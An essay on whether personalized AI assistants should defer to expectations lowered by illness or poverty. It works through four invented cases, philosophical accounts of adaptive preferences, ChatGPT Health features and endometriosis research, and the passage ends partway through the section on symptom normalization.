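# Should Personalized AI Assistants Defer to Preferences Shaped by Deprivation or Illness?

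## The question, four cases and the terms needed

A personalized AI assistant adjusts its answers to its user, often using what that person told it weeks or months earlier. This can include expectations, such as how much pain is ordinary, what a college ought to cost, or which subjects are better left alone. Long illness or poverty can lead a person to expect less than they could have, and an assistant that caters to those lowered expectations may help keep them low. But an assistant that dismisses them may mistake a considered view for damage done by illness or poverty. Philosophers and clinicians have written about such expectations for decades, mostly without assistants in mind, so much of what we can conclude about assistants is inferred from older work on people.

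The four people below are invented, as illustrations of how differently the problem can look.

A 30-year-old woman has had severe period pain since she was 13. She asks her assistant to plan a work trip around the two days a month she spends in bed. When it asks about the pain, she says this is normal for her.

A student from a poor family asks which nearby college is cheapest, but doesn't ask about grants or colleges further away.

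A wheelchair user is content with their life and has told the assistant so. They ask it about travel, work and a leaking tap, and do not want it to bring up cures.

A person in a depressive episode wants to abandon a treatment they chose while they were well. The assistant still has the conversation in which they explained why they chose it.

Each of these users has made their wishes plain. The assistant defers if it acts on those wishes, treating the user's present expectation as settling what help to give. It pushes back if it offers information, a question or a recommendation that challenges the expectation, which can be as mild as asking the woman whether she has ever told a doctor. Few people would want the same policy for all four users. The wheelchair user may have no lowered expectation. Their contentment may be an accurate report of a good life, and if so, it would be rude for an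 assistant to keep probing it. The depressed person's present wish contradicts the one they expressed when well, so an assistant that defers still has to decide which wish to follow.

### A belief, a rating and a want

"Lowered expectation" is a loose term, and it covers three things that hardship can reduce separately.

One is a belief about what is normal or possible. The woman's remark that her pain is normal for her could mean that it happens every month, which is true. It could also mean that periods are like this for everybody, or that nobody can do anything about it, and either of those beliefs may be false. If she has come to regard the pain as ordinary and so not worth reporting or treating, this is called symptom normalization.

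A rating is different because two people can score the same sensation differently without either being wrong. Suppose a questionnaire asks her to score her pain from 0 to 10 and she answers 4, because she has kept the top of the scale for the worst month she remembers. Someone with less experience of pain might call the same sensation an 8. Researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in a person's standards, priorities or concepts that changes what their self-rating means. If the wheelchair user scores their life at 8 out of 10, the score alone doesn't show whether they have changed how they use the scale or their life is going well.

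An adaptive preference is one that has shifted to fit the options hardship left open, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes it faulty. The student may want the nearby college because the family never had money for anything else. The student may also want it to stay near a younger brother at home, and would choose it even with a full scholarship to any college.

In practice, an assistant can correct a person's belief without overriding what the person wants. It can tell the woman that severe monthly pain is a reason to see a doctor and that treatments exist. She may still decide that she has had enough of clinics for one year, and that decision stands, now based on better information. The assistant can tell the student that a college with a higher listed price sometimes costs less after grants, and then find the cheapest nearby college, as the student asked.

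By contrast, an assistant that quietly puts the distant college at the top of the list and leaves out the nearby one overrides what the student wants without improving their beliefs. That is much closer to paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good.

The separation is not always this neat. The wheelchair user does not want information about cures, so even an accurate sentence on the subject goes against their wishes. In the depressive episode, the belief ("this treatment will never help me") and the want (to stop) may have the same cause, and a correction that would work on a healthy person may have no effect. A prior question is whether the person has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh information about a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Depression does not by itself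 show that someone lacks this capacity.

### Normal compared with what

When the woman calls her pain normal, she is judging it against a personal baseline, which is an estimate of what is usual for one person based on that person's own history. Personal baselines are useful for detecting change. If her pain doubled next month, comparing it with her own past would show the increase at once, while comparing it with other people's pain might not. But she has never had an adult year without the pain, so comparing this month with any month since she was 13 shows no change.

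The obvious remedy is a population standard, a benchmark from outside the person. People use "not normal" to mean a departure from any of at least three such benchmarks, which differ greatly in authority.

A statistical average describes how much pain people who menstruate typically report, but it doesn't establish what should be done about that pain. A symptom can deserve treatment even if it is common, and a rare trait can be harmless.

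A common social belief is what the people around her take to be true, for instance that periods hurt and women put up with it. Her expectation may have come from that belief, in which case checking it against the belief would only confirm it. People around the wheelchair user may instead assume that life in a wheelchair must be unhappy, and an assistant that adopted this belief would press cures on somebody who is fine.

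An expert threshold is a cutoff that specialists set for a particular purpose, such as the severity at which clinicians advise an examination. This is usually the benchmark the woman needs. It reflects judgments about which harms are worth treating, and a patient can understand the threshold and still disagree with those judgments.

The difference matters especially for language models because developers train them on text from the open internet, social media, academic databases and other sources. That text includes clinical guidance, survey results and folklore. This suggests, but does not prove, that a model's default use of "normal" mixes all three benchmarks, and that an assistant should therefore say which one it is using.

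### What an assistant keeps

*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide from the US policy organization Center for Democracy & Technology, describes personalization as altering a system based on information about individual users or groups of users. The simplest form needs no storage, as when a user mentions their neighborhood in a question about restaurants and the system answers accordingly. Within one conversation, the software can also attach earlier messages, or a summary of them, to each new request. The guide compares this short-term memory to sticky notes.

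Personalized assistants have long-term memory, which means the software saves chat logs, summaries or particular details and gives them to the model in later conversations. Sometimes the user decides what to save ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), and sometimes the system picks out details without instruction. Here, "memory" means any information an assistant keeps from past conversations or connected records and uses in later answers. A user profile is a summary of the person's traits, circumstances and preferences that the model receives with a request. The underlying model is usually the same for everyone, and only the material it receives differs.

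So the assistant could keep the woman's remark after she closes the window and include a line such as "has painful periods, normal for her" with her questions for years. Sampson and Bogen add that when a system builds its profiles by analyzing behavior, it can be hard to tell which characteristics it has captured, let alone to let users see or control them.

### Medical records in ChatGPT

In 2026 this became an ordinary consumer matter. On January 7, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a separate health space within the chatbot, with a waitlist and a small group of early users. The space kept its own memories of health conversations, which were never used in other chats. Users could also give the assistant standing instructions to avoid sensitive topics, which is roughly what the wheelchair user wants.

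OpenAI at first kept health separate from the rest of ChatGPT, but it found that early users held over 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in the app, often in the middle of talk about meals or recipes. Since the general US release on July 23, users have been able to let the assistant draw on connected medical records and Apple Health data in any conversation, as OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. By default it asks permission each time, but users can switch to "always allow". Records can come from hospital systems that use Epic or Oracle Health software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from the 230 million it gave in January.

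Two details of the July release bear on lowered expectations. First, one advertised use is to compare a new result with the user's earlier ones. This is a personal baseline, with the strengths and the blind spot described above. Second, OpenAI states that the assistant can form memories from health conversations but does not form them directly from connected records. The woman's description of her pain can therefore become a lasting memory while a laboratory result in her file does not, although the assistant can still consult the file when she allows it. The file may not help, though, because no doctor would have recorded the pain if she never reported it.

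OpenAI does hold the system to outside standards. Physicians write the rubrics for its health evaluations, which set expert thresholds for accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation (whether the answer tells people to seek care when they need it). The list does not mention users who have stopped noticing that something is wrong, though a rubric on context or escalation could cover them.

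OpenAI has since added more features. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list personalized explanations of individual health metrics from September 28 and, from September 29, "dots", which are agents that keep working between conversations. On October 2, the company opened its Finances feature, which connects bank accounts, to US users on the free plan and on Go, a subscription plan. An assistant answering the student could now see the student's bank balance, and might treat a small balance as another reason to search only for the cheapest option.

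Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* that the November 19 update brought the health feature to Android phones, the desktop app and dots, which can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. A dot can raise a subject unprompted, so the assistant may now have to choose between deferring and pushing back before the user asks a question. As of late November, the feature was still limited to adults in the United States. The rules on training may have loosened since July, when OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that use connected health data. Faisal writes that such conversations now follow each user's training setting.

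### Gabriel's argument

The worry that an AI system might serve a preference too faithfully is older than these products. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, asks what a system should align with and considers several candidates: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behavior reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, and values. Gabriel mostly considers one person with one artificial agent, so the discussion applies well to personal assistants.

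Revealed preferences have several attractions. The data can be observed, economists have studied the approach for a long time, and an agent that infers what people want can respond without waiting for orders. But the inference is unreliable because many different sets of goals fit the same behavior, a problem that computer scientists call degeneracy. The student's search fits a love of home and a belief that everywhere else is out of reach equally well. Behavior also reveals preferences only about choices that people actually face, and nobody has offered this student a funded place in another city.

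Gabriel gives three reasons why preferences may be a poor guide even when an AI infers them correctly. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction for example. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed in 1999 that a person with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone from better circumstances. Such people may want less because they mistakenly believe that this is all they are entitled to hope for. An AI that responds to their preferences then acts on compromised data that reflect entrenched discrimination. Gabriel extends the point to preferences combined with expressed intentions, so it also covers assistants that rely on what users say, not only on their behaviour.

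Gabriel's account of adaptation treats a reduced want and a false belief about entitlement as one thing, but the cases above separate them. The remedy depends on which is involved. If the student wants little only because of the false belief, aligning the assistant with informed preferences would be enough, because the want will change once the student has the facts. If the student still wants little after learning the facts, an assistant aligned with informed preferences would respect that. Gabriel accepts that this standard has limits, since on David Hume's view full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including self-harm.

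Aligning an assistant with the user's objective interests would address the preferences that better information doesn't change. Lists of what makes a life go well usually include physical health, education, social relationships and autonomy, and Gabriel thinks disagreement about the core of such lists is fairly narrow. But people who agree on the core may still disagree widely about what is best for a particular person. An assistant that gave most weight to physical health would bring up cures with the wheelchair user, while one that gave most weight to autonomy would not. Gabriel prefers principles that combine some direction by the user with objective constraints and are chosen by a process that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

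The argument is philosophical, and Gabriel tested no system. It shows that adapted preferences can mislead an AI, but not how often they do. It also gives no way to tell an adapted preference from a merely modest one. An assistant would need to make that distinction before treating the student with the younger brother differently from the student who never knew about grants.

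## When hardship makes a preference a poor guide

Philosophers have been trying since the early 1980s to distinguish preferences adapted to hardship from merely modest ones, but their proposed tests give conflicting results even in simple cases. Some tests are based on how a preference formed, and others on what the preference is for and whether it leaves the person badly off. Most of these philosophers were thinking about governments and development agencies, so applying their work to AI assistants requires inference.

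To apply the tests to the earlier cases, we first need to state each person's preference and the alternative. The woman with period pain prefers planning around the pain to seeing a doctor. The student prefers the cheapest nearby college to the others. The wheelchair user prefers their current life to one spent looking for a cure.

### How the preference formed

Much of the debate goes back to a question that the social theorist Jon Elster put to utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, uses the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If somebody keeps the grapes from the fox, a utilitarian has to count this as no loss, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because it expected never to get them, so its lack of interest is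 a poor reason to withhold them. Elster reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for wants formed this way, a narrower and more critical sense than the neutral one used here.

Elster objects to how adaptive preferences form. When people can't have something, they unconsciously come to see it as less desirable, which relieves the pain of wanting it. As Robeyns explains in the LibreTexts chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's test does not depend on whether the person ends up living well.

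*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) describes, by contrast, a fox that accepts it cannot reach the grapes and consciously cultivates a taste for a sweeter fruit that hangs lower. This is character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own wants. The ancient Stoics practised it as a discipline, and Elster accepts that wants shaped this way can be free.

Suppose the student once hoped to study in another city, saw the listed price, and a month later was telling friends that everyone there is a snob. That looks like sour grapes. If the student instead was miserable for a while and then decided to build a good life close to home, that is character planning, which Elster would not object to. The student would type the same search in either case. The wheelchair user, too, may have decided to care more about things they can do sitting down, or may have drifted into it. The woman's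 case is harder to classify because, if nobody told her that treatment existed, she may never have had a desire for it to give up.

A test based on awareness also flags many harmless changes. Begon borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's example of people who dreamed as children of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player. Most of them lose the ambition without deciding to, and this is often a good thing.

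Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, looks for a better way to use a preference's history to identify authentic preferences, meaning those whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better. For example, a woman in a sexist company gives up her hope of running it and now sincerely prefers a smaller role. We can still ask whether her life would go better if she wanted something else and the workplace had not been so unfair.

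A preference can be authentic even if it has an outside cause or another person influenced it. Hearing Handel causes people to want more Handel, and this does them no harm, even if a friend lent them the recording. A preference can also be inauthentic without anyone else's influence, as with an addiction that nobody encouraged.

Colburn proposes instead that a preference is inauthentic when it has a covert explanation, meaning that its true explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who holds it. An explanation that the person has merely forgotten is not covert, since a Handel lover who has forgotten the friend's loan can remember it and still love Handel. But the fox cannot comfortably keep calling the grapes sour once it sees that it does so only because they are too high.

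Colburn's test seems to count preferences as authentic even when the people who hold them need help. The student may say openly, "We never had money, so I only looked nearby." Nothing in that explanation is hidden, so the preference could be authentic even though the student has never heard of grants. The woman may know that she got her view of periods from her mother. Both lack information, and a search for hidden causes would not reveal that.

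Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, goes further and argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences that form covertly. Bruckner instead considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however they came by it. Breakey discusses this test in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) and illustrates its appeal with Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. It would be strange to take tennis away from her out of respect for her autonomy.

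Bruckner's test suits the wheelchair user, who can think about their life and stand by it, and the student who wants to stay near a younger brother. It is also easier for an assistant to apply than Colburn's, because an assistant can ask the person. But people reflect with the beliefs they have. The woman might think hard about her pain and endorse her way of living with it because she believes no treatment exists. Breakey expects informed adaptations to survive reflection but not mistaken ones, so the result depends largely on the quality of the person's information.

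### Five ways to give something up

Breakey argues that critics of adaptive preferences conflate several psychological changes. The table lists the five that Breakey distinguishes, along with invented remarks from the student.

| Change | What happens | What the student might say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | The want remains, but the person believes it is wrong to have it or act on it | "I'd love to go, but leaving my family would be selfish." |
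| Resignation | The want remains, but the person has learned that their wants achieve nothing or count for nothing | "I'd love to go, but nobody asks people like me." |
| Hellenistic adaptation | The want itself fades, because holding on to it made the person unhappy | "I wanted it for years and I'm happier now that I don't." |
| Sour grapes | The person forms an unsupported belief that the thing is not worth having | "The teaching there is no better anyway." |
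| Negative habituation | The person works up a dislike that covers the want, which returns if the thing becomes available | "I can't stand that place." |

Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, named after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought happiness depended on having wants that one can fulfill. Hopeless wants bring disappointment and worry, and take up effort a person could put into something else. Giving them up can also make a person freer, because someone whose wants depend on other people is at their mercy. Breakey argues that this need not make life small, since a person can still pursue difficult goals and learn to value the pursuit as well as the result.

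Unlike Elster, Breakey doesn't require a deliberate program of self-improvement. Someone who burns old photographs after a breakup, or tells themselves to grow up, is shaping their wants to some extent. Breakey even allows the change to be largely unconscious, as long as the person knows on some level that they aren't getting what they want, is unhappy about it, and has no reason to expect things to improve.

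The student's case depends on that last condition. Without any knowledge of grants, the student had no reason to expect an affordable place elsewhere, so letting go of the idea was sensible. But that decision was based on incomplete facts, and it may be worth reconsidering once the student learns of a grant.

Breakey also claims that the best-known examples of adaptive preferences often involve no change of preference. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman in an abusive marriage, who thought that abuse was painful and bad but that women had to put up with it. Vasanti was resigned to the abuse but had not come to prefer it. In such cases, Breakey recommends using argument and evidence to challenge the beliefs that keep people resigned, while accepting that their actual preferences may be their own.

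This seems to me the best description of the woman with period pain. Nobody is abusing her, but she too may see her pain as a woman's lot, and she would presumably be delighted to be rid of it. If so, it is much less paternalistic for an assistant to tell her about treatment than it would be if she had already considered treatment and turned it down.

Adapted preferences can also spread to people who don't need them. Breakey imagines a woman who, living under illiberal laws, reasonably comes to prefer not having a career. If she concludes that careers are wrong for all women, including her daughters, she has moved from Hellenistic adaptation to sour grapes. The student could make the same mistake by telling the younger brother that no distant college is ever worth it.

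In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew uses the mechanisms that form preferences to explain why some preferences formed under unjust pressure can support consent while others cannot. One example is a patient who agrees to risky surgery because films, schools and parents have all taught them that a life without work is worthless. Another is Holt, who never wanted children but gives in to pressure from a partner and a society that punishes childless people. Raising the child makes Holt pay close attention to parenthood and come to value it. Pettigrew thinks Holt could fully consent to a second child, even though the pressure that led to the first was unjust, because Holt had room to make up their own mind. The patient did not have that room, because their upbringing offered no alternative ways of thinking.

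The wheelchair user is in a position like Holt's, because living in a wheelchair for years involves paying a good deal of attention to what that life contains. The woman is closer to the surgical patient. She may have been free to decide what to do about her pain, but with little to base the decision on. Pettigrew's account covers only social pressure, so it doesn't settle what to make of a preference that pain or exhaustion produced directly.

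### What the preference is for

Gabriel cites Sen's observation that people can become reconciled to deprivation. Sen supported it with figures on self-reported health and concluded that satisfaction is a bad measure of how well people are doing. His alternative, the capability approach, measures what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished.

Nussbaum proposed a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health, bodily integrity and practical reason. In her view, we cannot tell whether a preference is a problem from how it formed. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to an impossibility and is better off. To distinguish that child from a woman who stops wanting enough food, we need an account of what people are entitled to expect.

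Nussbaum supports this with an example that Begon reports. An Indian organization for self-employed women made educational videos to help women become more aware of their options. Nussbaum argues that we call the effect progress because the women came to want things like economic independence. If the videos had taught them to stay hidden in the house all day, nobody would say their preferences had been corrected, however much thought had gone into the change.

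Nussbaum's approach gives a clear answer about the woman, since severe untreated pain is a failure of bodily health. It is less helpful for the student, who is going to college anyway. It also risks insulting the wheelchair user. If mobility and health are on the list, and anyone content without them must have adapted, then no amount of contentment could count in that person's favor. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected on these grounds. Begon adds that the approach may be circular, since the views of people with reliable preferences help to justify the list, and a preference counts as reliable only if it is for something on the list.

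Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, includes a safeguard against paternalism by making capability the political goal, meaning a real opportunity that people may decline to use. For an assistant, this would mean making sure that the woman knows how to get treatment, without pressing her to accept it. Nussbaum says only that the safeguard avoids paternalism "to some extent". Somebody still has to write the list of capabilities, and many of the women it is meant to help have not wanted everything on it.

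Serene Khader's 2011 book on women's empowerment has the most exact definition of this kind. A preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. It formed in conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. It would probably be different under better conditions.

Khader words the third condition in two ways, and the difference matters for an assistant. In the version that Robeyns quotes, the question is whether the person would have formed the preference under good conditions, which requires guessing about a life the person never lived. In the version given in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the question is whether the person might be persuaded to change the preference after examining it and experiencing something better, which can be at least partly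 tested.

All three conditions could hold for the woman. Losing two days a month to severe pain plausibly conflicts with basic flourishing. If the adults around her dismissed the pain, or if she had no access to a doctor, she formed her view in poor conditions. And she would probably change it if someone offered her a treatment that worked. But if she had already tried several treatments and disliked the side effects more than the pain, the third condition probably wouldn't hold.

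Khader's definition doesn't apply to the student, however, even if the student has never heard of a grant, because attending a cheap college near home is consistent with basic flourishing. Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague and minimal, because people in different cultures agree more about the basics than about the rest of a good life. The drawback is that her definition covers serious harm but not a smaller loss that one sentence of information might prevent.

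The wheelchair user's contentment does not meet the first condition unless there is a specific reason to think their life is going badly. Stramondo argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that both autonomy-based and well-being-based accounts rule out blanket claims that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgments of their own lives. An individual could still have a distorted view of their life, but using a wheelchair is not evidence that they do.

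### The objection from agency

Calling a person's preference adaptive can suggest that they are not competent to judge their own life. The people whose preferences are described this way are mostly poor, disabled or oppressed, and others already tend to ignore them. A theory meant to help them could give others another reason not to listen.

Khader takes the objection seriously and blames people's conditions rather than their minds. On her view, people with adaptive preferences are often making reasonable choices among bad options. They may fail to want what is good for them in some areas of life, but they look after themselves and even resist in others. She also describes three mistakes outsiders make when they think they have found an adaptive preference, and an assistant could make all three.

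One mistake is to assume that what a person chose from bad options is what they want most, as an assistant would if it read too much into the student's search. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) makes the related objection that critics of preference-based measures of well-being rely on a questionable concept of preference.

Another mistake is to overlook a trade-off. Khader describes a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing sex would anger her husband. She cares about her health, but she also needs his income and her physical safety. Likewise, the woman with period pain may avoid doctors because each appointment costs her a day's pay.

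An outsider may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Khader has cultural differences in mind, but an outsider could obviously make the same mistake about the wheelchair user.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the list of mistakes illuminating but is not convinced by the wider argument. Khader argues that adaptive preferences cannot be failures of autonomy because treating people as lacking autonomy would be disrespectful or ineffective. The reviewer replies that whether a description is respectful does not determine whether it is true. The reviewer also doubts that the label "adaptive preference" fits when a person chooses rationally and only the conditions need to change. Nothing is wrong with the preference in that case, and we could just say that the person made a choice under bad conditions.

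I think this second criticism is right and matters in practice. If an assistant recorded "low aspirations" in the student's profile when the problem was high rent, it would be describing a financial constraint as a character trait.

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, makes the agency objection to any test that begins from a theory of the good life. Nussbaum's approach can provide what Terlazzo calls primary recognition respect, which means letting people live by their own convictions, because nobody has to use the opportunities on Nussbaum's list. Secondary recognition respect is harder to give because it also requires recognizing people's preferences as valuable when they conflict with the list. A state that leaves people entirely free can still fail to give this second kind of respect if it regards what they want as a mistake.

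An assistant could be disrespectful in this second way without refusing a request. It might book the woman's trip exactly as she asked but keep notes describing her judgment about her body as unreliable, and those notes could affect how it answers her next question.

In later work Terlazzo proposes an alternative based on autonomy. It sets requirements for the options a person has, but leaves the person free to prefer any of them. If someone has had valuable options and still holds their preference after reflecting on them, the preference is their own, even if other people think it a poor choice. Someone who never had such options is insufficiently autonomous because of their circumstances, and we can criticize those circumstances without condemning what the person wants.

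This fits the student better than Khader's definition does. A student who stays near the brother after learning about a funded place in another city and thinking about it has made an autonomous choice, while one who stays without knowing about the place has not yet had the chance to make one. The woman's refusal of treatment would carry full weight once treatment was a real option for her. The wheelchair user needs to have had worthwhile ways to live, with work, company and buildings they can enter, but need not have had the option of walking.

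Terlazzo's proposal has its own difficulty, because someone must decide when an option is real. A grant that covers tuition but not rent may look like an alternative on a website but be useless to the student. The alternatives also have to be valuable, so someone must still judge value, though only the value of the options and not of the person's choice.

### A poor guide to what?

Begon thinks that much of this quarrel comes from using one term for two problems. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, which Begon calls a well-being adaptive preference. Or it may be a poor guide to what that person is owed, which Begon calls a justice adaptive preference. These can occur separately:

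- A kidnap victim who has become attached to the kidnapper has a preference that is a poor guide to both. The victim would be better off wanting freedom and getting it, and is entitled to it.
- The fox's preference is a poor guide only to its interests. It would be better off wanting the grapes and reaching them, but nobody owes it grapes.
- A malnourished mother who gives her food to her children may judge her own interests well, because she cares more about them than about herself, or because they will look after her later. Her willingness to go without is still no reason to give her less.

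The mother's case shows how one can set a preference aside for some purposes without calling anyone irrational. A government deciding who gets food aid should ignore her contentment, but someone helping her run her household should not. Breakey reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that an adaptive preference can justify a person in giving or refusing consent but not how others distribute resources and opportunities.

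Begon identifies justice adaptive preferences using a person's history and a list of central capabilities. If the person lacked those capabilities when a preference formed, the preference is suspect as evidence about what people are entitled to. We can rely on people's rejection of an opportunity only if they have had it, but they do not need to value it. This test is meant to avoid the circularity in Nussbaum's approach. A monk who gives up comforts after a life with other options is a reliable witness about whether comforts matter, but a woman who never had any is not.

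The list also changes with what a society can provide. Begon compares people in the 16th century with 20th-century widows who had similarly poor health and low expectations. Both groups might have been better off wanting and having better health, but only the widows were entitled to it. The same could be true of period pain. Accepting it was realistic when nobody could treat it, but a woman who accepts it today may be going without treatment she could reasonably expect.

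Begon separates the limitations that society imposes on disabled people from those that an impairment makes unavoidable. Someone who cannot walk and has no wheelchair may lack the central capability of mobility. With a wheelchair and accessible buildings, they have that capability, and there is no reason to discount their satisfaction. Chronic pain is different because changing buildings or attitudes does not remove it. Begon suspects that even people who have adapted to such pain would rarely deny that a life free of avoidable pain is worth having, but knows of no research on the question.

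A personal assistant usually faces the mother's household question rather than the government's. It is helping one person, so it should mostly consider whether the preference is a good guide to that person's interests. The student's wish for a cheap college may be an excellent guide, given the family's finances.

Suppose the company that runs the assistant found that users from poor neighborhoods seldom ask about grants, and therefore trained the assistant to mention grants to them less often. The company would be using adapted preferences to decide who hears about opportunities, which Begon and Breakey both warn against. Each answer could still look like good service to the user who received it.

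### Whether adaptation matters at all

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dorsey argues that philosophers have focused on the wrong feature. Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. Dorsey describes adaptive preferences, in a passage quoted in *Adaptation and illness severity*, as shaped by what is or seems available. Begon notes that this is true, in a sense, of nearly everything people want.

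A variation on the student's case gives one reason to agree. Imagine a second student, from a rich family, who picked up the same false belief about college costs from a careless friend and also rules out distant colleges because of the price. Hardship shaped only the first student's preference, but both students need to be told the same thing about grants. The false belief explains what has gone wrong in both cases, and the first student's poverty adds nothing to the explanation. The other tests are similar. Khader's first condition identifies a harm and Terlazzo's requirement identifies a lack of options, and either would be bad even for a person whose preferences had not adapted.

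Eftekhari disagrees in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, arguing that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. The student might once have meant "good teaching" by a good college and now mean "a short bus ride", while feeling that the standard hasn't changed. If that happens, the adapting itself is faulty in those cases, though not in general, and finding the fault would take close attention to how the person's use of words had changed.

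I think Dorsey is right about explanation, but adaptation can still be useful as evidence. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study. Among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to do so. This suggests that when a poor teenager rules out further study, it is worth checking whether they know what is on offer, though it doesn't show that any one of those 16-year-olds chose badly.

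The same chapter gives reasons for restraint, including the development researcher David Clark's finding of "only limited support" for the claim that poor people adapt their preferences as widely as some theorists suppose. Researchers can look for differences in aspiration by class or gender, but Robeyns warns that they cannot always remove the effects of unjust adaptation from the data. If an assistant's only information were that a user was poor, it would have even less evidence about whether that user's preference had adapted.

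### What an assistant would have to know

To apply Elster's or Colburn's test, an assistant needs to know how a preference formed, and a chat history records part of that. Suppose the student asked about colleges in three cities in September, saw the prices, and by October was calling all the colleges overrated. The log would contain the sequence Elster describes, perhaps in more detail than the student remembers. But the woman formed her expectation as a teenager, long before she had an assistant, so the assistant has only her own account. That account is nearly useless for Colburn's test, because a covert explanation is one she could not give.

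To apply Nussbaum's or Khader's test, an assistant needs a theory of flourishing, which it can't get from chat history. If it learned what matters in life from the woman's own messages, it would learn the expectation it was supposed to check. The developers have to supply the theory and answer for it. The chat history can provide facts to apply it to, such as the two days a month she spends in bed.

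Terlazzo's alternative requires knowing which options a person has really had. A log can help with this. It may show that the student read about a funded place, asked two questions about it and decided to stay at home, which is decent evidence that the preference has survived reflection. If a log doesn't mention grants, that is much weaker evidence that the student didn't know about them, since they may have learned about them at school. The log also won't show whether the student could afford an option that looked available. Begon's test has the same problem, because it depends on whether the person has ever had the opportunity they reject.

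Khader's third condition requires predicting what the person would want in better circumstances. If the woman once lived in a city with a good clinic and told the assistant then that she wanted treatment, that is useful evidence. Someone who has been poor or ill all their life has no such record. The assistant can reasonably test whether a preference comes from ignorance by giving the user better information and seeing whether the preference changes. It cannot test the effect of a higher income or a doctor who listens, because it cannot provide either. If the student hears about a grant and still declines, the preference may be settled, or the student may have correctly worked out that the money would not cover the rent.

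Bruckner's test relies least on the log, because the assistant can ask the person whether they stand by their preference and why. Their answer will be only as reliable as the information they base it on.

In *Before we judge the preference*, the bioethicist Heidarifar (2026) also suggests that, before judging a preference, clinicians find out how it came to make sense to the patient, then whether the patient has realistic alternatives, and, if not, what would have to change to create them. An assistant could ask the woman the first two questions in an ordinary conversation and learn more from her replies than from a year of stored remarks about painful periods. It might learn that the only clinic near her is closed on her days off.

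## How patients come to treat symptoms as normal

Many women with endometriosis spent years believing, like the woman planning her work trip, that their pain was normal. In this disease, tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside the womb, which can cause severe pain and infertility. Urazbayeva, Amirtayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiology, Risk Factors, Diagnosis, and Comorbidities of Endometriosis*, report that it affects about 5–10% of women of reproductive age in the general population. Diagnosis often takes years, and researchers have questioned both patients and clinicians to find out why.

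The woman in the example may not have endometriosis, since period pain can be severe without any other disease behind it.

### From a symptom to no appointment

Most young people with period pain never seek care for it. The 2024 evidence synthesis *What is known about adolescent dysmenorrhoea in (and for) community health settings?* cites a systematic review in which only 11% had sought care.

Some patients may treat pain as normal because they have never known anything different. Karavadra, Semlyen and colleagues (2025), in *‘I don’t know what normal has been’*, interviewed 15 women with confirmed endometriosis at a British teaching hospital. Many first had symptoms as teenagers and had no earlier, healthier periods to compare them with. The title quotes a participant whose periods had been heavy and very painful since her first, so she assumed that periods were like that. *The help-seeking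 experiences of adolescents and youth with endometriosis*, a systematic review from 2026, found that young people in 15 studies had struggled to tell normal period pain from abnormal.

The length of the delay fits this explanation. *Time to Diagnose Endometriosis* (De Corte, Klinghardt et al., 2024) includes an Italian survey of 689 women. Those whose symptoms began between ages 9 and 19 waited an average of 14.8 years for a diagnosis, compared with 2.9 years for those whose symptoms began after 30. Doctors may also be slower to suspect the disease in teenagers, so the missing baseline probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

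People who have no healthy past to compare with compare themselves with each other. *When Menstrual Pain Becomes Care‐Worthy* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 women aged 18 to 31 in southwest China whose period pain disrupted their daily lives. Seven had never consulted anyone about it. One, a construction technician, said that she would see a doctor if she were the only person with such pain, but that since most women have it, she would go only if it became unbearable.

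Comparing symptoms with relatives can be especially misleading. One of the British women heard from her mother that her grandmother's periods had been bad too, and concluded that women in her family might just be built that way. If several women in a family have the same untreated disease, their symptoms will seem normal when they compare them.

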